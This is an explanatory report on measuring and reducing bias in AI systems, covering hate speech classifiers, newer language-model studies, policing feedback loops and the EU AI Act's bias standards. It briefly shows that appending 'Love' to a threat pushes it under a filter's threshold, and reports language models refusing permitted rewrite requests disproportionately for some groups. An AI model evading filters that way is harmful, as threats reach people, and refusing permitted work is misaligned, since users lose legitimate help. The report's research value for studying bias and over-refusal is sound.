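Posts in the highest group were at least one and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in the lowest. This doesn't prove bias against Black authors, since the researchers did not know who had written the posts and dialect estimates are unreliable for short texts. They could not repeat the analysis in German or Italian because they had no comparable tools.

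Invented sentences also lack a speaker, a listener and a conversation, which can determine whether the same words are a friend's joke or a stranger's threat. A biased score also doesn't always harm someone, because a moderator may overrule it. Still, FRA's report points out that statistical evidence from such tests can help a person who claims discrimination establish a case that the other side must answer.

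### Finding the words behind a score

Explanation methods can show which words or other features contributed most to a decision. Wazir recommends them for testing fairness in language systems that are too large to inspect directly. The consortium used one called LIME, which gives each word a value for how much it raised or lowered the score.

The English model 3 gave "I am a lesbian" a 95% probability of being offensive, and LIME attributed this almost entirely to "lesbian". The model gave "love all Irish. Muslims" a 94% probability. "Muslims" raised the score by far more than "love" lowered it, and "Irish" had little effect. Developers can use such results to decide what to examine next, including words nobody had planned to swap.

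It also exposes ways to fool a model. "Kill all Europeans" scored 73%, but adding the word "Love" at the end reduced the score to 45%, so a filter with a 50% threshold would let the threat through.

Even with an explanation, someone still has to decide whether a word should affect the score. A slur should raise it in many sentences, but whether "Muslims" should is a decision people have to make. LIME also explains only one prediction at a time, so measuring how often the problem occurs requires error rates, not just a few striking examples.

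### Identity terms and languages in newer models

Language models have gone through several generations since the consortium did its work in 2021. Recent tests suggest that the problem has mostly changed rather than disappeared.

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested hate speech detectors on text written by language models. All but one had trouble with text about gay people. Google's Perspective detector correctly flagged 87 samples in this group and wrongly flagged 508, so about 85% of its flags were wrong. In one harmless sample, the speaker was glad to be gay. The detectors also did worse on text from GPT-4 and GPT-5 than on text from the older GPT-3.5.

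Large language models instructed to classify hate speech seem to behave differently. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that they still recognise hatred against some groups less reliably than against others, much as classifiers did in 2021. But differences in false alarms largely disappeared when the researchers changed only the identity in a sentence. The remaining differences came mainly from reclaimed slurs (insults that a group has adopted for its own use), which the test material contained only for certain groups. Such uneven test material doesn't explain the FRA results, because the consortium used the same templates for every group. The newer models may react less to a word like "gay" on its own than Perspective does.

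Language models can also be biased in which requests they refuse. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hate speech so that it was no longer hateful. The models refused disproportionately often when the original attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology. A swap test that compared only offensiveness scores would not reveal this.

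ALAIT reports that advances in detection have mainly benefited English and apply less well to languages such as German and Italian. But Im and colleagues found fewer mistaken refusals overall in their multilingual data than in English, although the groups affected varied with the language. A good result in English is therefore weak evidence of how a model will treat the same groups in German.

Very large models are also harder to test. Wazir told MOSTLY AI that outsiders struggle to understand what data went into them and what happens inside them, and that chatbots go through another layer of training to learn conversation. Older tests look for one kind of bias, so developers can adjust a model until it passes while the bias remains in a form the test cannot detect.

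She cited "Lipstick on a Pig", a paper by Gonen and Goldberg, which found that word embeddings kept their underlying associations even after developers had removed stereotyped analogies, such as those linking men with one job and women with another. A chatbot trained to respond well to "I am Muslim" could likewise pass the FRA study's test and still give worse career advice to someone who mentions going to a mosque.

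## Mitigating bias, documenting decisions and monitoring use

When a test reveals unwanted bias, the provider and the deployer can take the measures below, which draw on recommendations by FRA and leiwand.ai. The measures appear roughly in the order they arise during a system's life. Whether the provider or the deployer takes a measure depends on what each controls. The examples again come from the supermarket chain.

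| Measure | Who takes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or extend the data | Provider, often with records from the deployer | The provider relabels old CVs so that running a parents' association counts as leadership |
| Change the model or its thresholds | Provider | The provider chooses Model B, which is about as accurate for older managers as for younger ones |
| Limit reliance on the output | Deployer, following limits the provider states | Recruiters may not reject anyone on the ranking alone |
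| Train users | Deployer, with information from the provider | Recruiters learn that the tool misjudges people who are new to German |
| Monitor and re-test | Both | The chain compares rankings and hires by group, and the provider repeats its tests after each update |
| Decline to deploy | Either | The chain does not use the tool for apprentices |

A better model does not help much if people act on its output without checking it. FRA's *Bias in Algorithms* reports that the Dutch tax authorities used algorithms that wrongly labelled around 26,000 parents, many with an immigration background, as having committed childcare benefit fraud. The authorities made the parents repay large sums, which caused them serious financial and psychological difficulties.

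FRA wants both providers and deployers to assess high-risk systems before use and regularly afterwards. It also recommends keeping a "clean" source of fresh data that the model's predictions have not influenced. The chain could create one by asking recruiters to read the top 20 CVs plus ten chosen at random from the other 180. If two of those ten were good candidates, the tool would have passed over about 36 in all. Ten CVs are too few for a reliable estimate, so the chain would have to combine results from many vacancies.

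A decision not to deploy AI can also apply to a whole field. FRA concludes that predictive policing needs deeper investigation before it can be deployed safely. leiwand.ai's article *Bias in Algorithms* goes further and describes current algorithmic decision systems as unsuitable for completely automated tasks.

### Slowing a feedback loop in policing

FRA's report discusses two technical remedies for the feedback loop in the police simulation. Regularisation adds a mathematical restriction that keeps predictions from becoming too extreme. In the simplified calculation in the previous section, one district had 10% more crime than the other, and its share of patrols grew towards 100%. Suppose the program instead moves each new allocation part of the way back towards an even split:

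new share of patrols = w × 50% + (1 − w) × share of the latest patrol records

| Strength of the restriction (w) | Share of patrols the first district ends up with |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 50% |

The first district has 52% of the crime, so a value of 0.5 works well here. A weaker restriction still exaggerates the difference, and a much stronger one gives the records almost no influence. The best value also depends on where the records come from. If residents reported every crime, the best value would be 0, because the records would already be accurate. FRA warns that developers must choose the restriction carefully, so that it prevents feedback loops but leaves the predictions useful.

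Down-sampling, which FRA takes from 2018 work by Ensign and colleagues, corrects for the extra crime records that extra patrols produce. The program keeps only some records of the crimes that patrols find, and a smaller share where there are more patrols. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one gets 80% of the patrols and logs 80 crimes while the other logs 20. If the program keeps one in four of the first district's records and all of the second's, each district has 20 and the next patrols are split evenly.

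Down-sampling doesn't work for a district that no patrol visits, because there are no records to keep. It also assumes that a patrol is equally likely to notice a crime in either district. If officers are more vigilant in one and log twice as many offences per patrol there, down-sampling leaves that two-to-one difference in place.

FRA therefore also recommends measures outside the software. Police forces can make officers aware of how their behaviour affects the records and how predictions can fail. They can also encourage people to report crime. In an FRA survey, 25% of people who had not reported a burglary expected the police to do nothing about it, and 7% cited a general lack of trust. Affected communities can tell developers and police about problems that neither has noticed.

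In the simulations, correcting historical crime data did not seem very effective on its own, while regularisation had some success. FRA recommends combining several measures.

### How a fix can hide bias from a test

Wazir's warning that developers may only hide a bias draws on *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which examined two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings. Both methods subtracted the numbers for "she" from those for "he" to get a "gender direction", and counted a word as biased if it leaned along that direction. One method removed this lean from words that are not gendered by definition, such as "nurse". The other trained new embeddings with most of the gender information in one number, which users could leave out.

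Both methods greatly reduced bias on that measure. Gonen and Goldberg then checked whether a program could still tell which gender each word had originally leaned toward. In the first test, it sorted the 1,000 most strongly gendered words into two groups by similarity. In the second, it learned from 1,000 gendered words and classified another 4,000. Guessing would get about half right.

| Method | Sorting, before and after the fix | Classifying, before and after the fix |
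|---|---|---|
| Removing the lean | 99.9% → 92.5% | 98.3% → 88.9% |
| Training new embeddings | 100% → 85.6% | 98.7% → 96.5% |

The methods left most similarities between words unchanged. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg warned that a program sorting CVs could use such links to favour men even if it was not given the applicants' sex. They tested strongly gendered words, so the results would probably be weaker for ordinary vocabulary. They also did not show that any product used the remaining information.

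Modern language models can have a similar problem. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions that can't be answered from the information given. In one, an old man talks to a much younger man in a park, and the model has to say who has trouble remembering things. The correct answer is "unknown". An indirect version replaces the ages with clues, giving Person A wrinkles and Person B smooth skin.

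The eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, correctly answered "unknown" 87% of the time on average when the question named the groups. With indirect clues, they did so only 27% of the time. When the clue was irrelevant, such as owning a blue pen, every open-weight model scored at least 93%, so the unusual format did not cause the drop.

The researchers also calculated a bias score, which is zero if a model's guesses show no overall lean towards or against stereotypes:

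bias score = share of questions on which the model guesses × (2 × share of guesses that fit the stereotype − 1)

The open-weight models' average score rose from 0.05 with named groups to 0.31 with indirect clues. Llama 3.3 70B guessed on 79% of the indirect questions and scored 0.39, which means roughly three quarters of its guesses fit the stereotype. GPT-5-mini guessed on 58% but scored only 0.09, because its guesses were split much more evenly between fitting the stereotype and contradicting it.

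Of the three closed models, only Claude 4.5 Haiku had a higher bias score with indirect clues, and that score was just 0.10. The problem therefore varies a lot between models, and none of those tested is among today's strongest. Fairness instructions with five worked examples reduced the open-weight models' average score to 0.06, but their score for caste, down from 0.60, was still 0.23.

In other tests, models pair words. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in English and Spanish.

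Whether a model reasons before answering can also affect its measured bias. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used a pairing test on 15 stereotypes. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement with the stereotype. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.49. A company that tests a model only with reasoning on therefore can't assume the result holds with reasoning off.

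Psychologists disagree about what the human version of the pairing test measures. A model's high score is a reason to examine its decisions, but does not prove that they are unfair. The provider of the recruitment tool could keep some tests secret from the developers who adjust the model, and include CVs with indirect clues to gender, such as attendance at a girls' school.

### What to record, and for whom

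Wazir told MOSTLY AI that teams should record a system's purpose, the function it optimises, how they tested it and why they chose their criteria. She distinguishes this transparency from explainability, which concerns the factors behind a particular result. In her comparison with physics, transparency covers the experiments and background research that led to a principle, while explainability means writing down the formula and deriving a conclusion from it.

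As with data records, different people need different parts of the documentation. A tester, for example, needs details from the developer, while too much information can be as bad for a consumer as none.

Wazir thinks it is very hard to be fair without being transparent, but transparency alone does not make a system fair. If the recruitment tool's provider published Model A's error rates and still offered the model for sale, older applicants would be no better off unless the chain refused to buy it or a regulator stepped in.

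Companies may also stay silent to protect trade secrets or to avoid admitting that they have no proper risk management. Wazir said nobody should be surprised when companies save money by skipping effort that the law does not require. Her example of good practice was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. She called it a non-profit, but it is a commercial company, which suggests that openness and profit are easier to combine than she thought.

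Wazir has worked on turning this idea into a standard. *EU AI Act and Standards* (Wazir, 2024) lists her as project editor of ISO/IEC 12792, an international standard that classifies the kinds of information people can disclose about an AI system. An editor manages the draft, but the committee agrees on its content. ISO and IEC published the standard in 2025 (Portail Qualité, *AI ACT and Standardization*, 2026).

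### The Algorithmic Bias Risk Radar

Records of past failures can also help a team decide what to test. leiwand.ai and the Technical University of Vienna worked on the Algorithmic Bias Risk Radar from June 2024 to November 2025, with funding from the Austrian agency FFG. They planned a database of incidents in which AI systems had discriminated or shown bias. They also planned a prototype that would compare a new system with these cases using statistics, machine learning and knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. A company buying recruitment software could then see what had gone wrong with similar tools before testing its own.

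FFG lists the project as completed, and its summary of the final report describes a finished database as the basis for an early-warning tool. leiwand.ai's page *ABRRA* still describes the tool as under development and expected in 2026. Neither source reports a release or gives results from users.

Like police records, an incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported. Few rejected applicants learn that a tool ranked them low, so the database could make failures in recruitment look rarer than they are.

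### The AI Act and the new standard on bias

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, to examine their data for possible bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce certain kinds. These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act. According to the European Commission's timeline, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

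The amended Act also has a new Article 4a on using sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, providers of high-risk systems may do this exceptionally, if it is strictly necessary and they protect people's rights. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change as extending the existing legal basis. FRA supported an earlier version in 2022, with safeguards. The rule could help the recruitment tool's provider check how its ranking treats people with disabilities, which it had not tested because its records did not show who was disabled.

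The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies do not have to use them, but a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The Commission calls standards "decisive for legal certainty". It had asked for them by August 2025, but the standards bodies did not finish in time.

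prEN 18283 is the draft on bias. StandICT.eu funded a short fellowship for Wazir's contribution to it. The scope in DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) covers assessing and treating bias that comes from data or from design choices. Work began in November 2024, and DIN, the German standards body, now lists a draft dated November 2026.

ISO/IEC's earlier *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), known as TS 12791, also covers the whole lifecycle. It describes techniques that do not depend on the context, and applies only to systems that sort cases into categories or predict numbers, so it would cover the recruitment tool but not a chatbot that writes career advice. The newer draft, prEN 18283, is not limited to such systems. It also sets requirements and is intended to support compliance with European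 law, while TS 12791 describes good practice.

### Who decides which bias is unwanted?

Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, object that the AI Act hands difficult questions of value to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. These bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to decide what counts as acceptable bias, and if they try to get everyone affected to agree, they may never succeed. Their standards could also be too vague to help or too rigid for the many uses of AI. Davis and Schmidt acknowledge that standards offer expertise and legal certainty, and that finding a better solution within the EU's system is harder than criticising this one.

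The scope of prEN 18283 avoids part of this problem. It includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", so the committee does not have to define fairness for every use. But this leaves much of the decision to companies. The supermarket chain's specification counts a long absence as failure, so lower scores for women who took maternity leave follow from the specification. The chain could argue that this bias was not "unwanted". The wording also leaves open what happens if the deployer objects to a bias that the provider accepts.

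That argument has limits. The scope "includes" such bias, so the standard may cover other kinds too. Discrimination law applies whatever the specification says, and following a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only with the AI Act. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (February 2026), which reports on the committee's work, described the draft as covering bias that the provider or deployer did not intend. That description fits the maternity case better, because nobody had intended to penalise mothers.

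Wazir makes a practical case for the standard. Her 2024 slides list what small firms need to know, including whether a rule applies to their product and what they have to do. On StandICT.eu, she argues that auditors and regulators also benefit when developers manage bias more systematically. An auditor who finds no test results by age can point to an unmet requirement, which is harder if every firm uses its own procedure. This is a good reason to standardise how companies look for bias and record their decisions, but it does not answer Davis and Schmidt's question of who should decide which bias is acceptable.

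The wording may still change. A related draft on quality management failed its first vote and received 1,288 comments, according to ETUC, but Portail Qualité listed it as a published standard by July 2026. The worker representatives and equality bodies that the CPDP panel wanted to involve could press for a rule requiring companies to record every bias they decide to accept and why.
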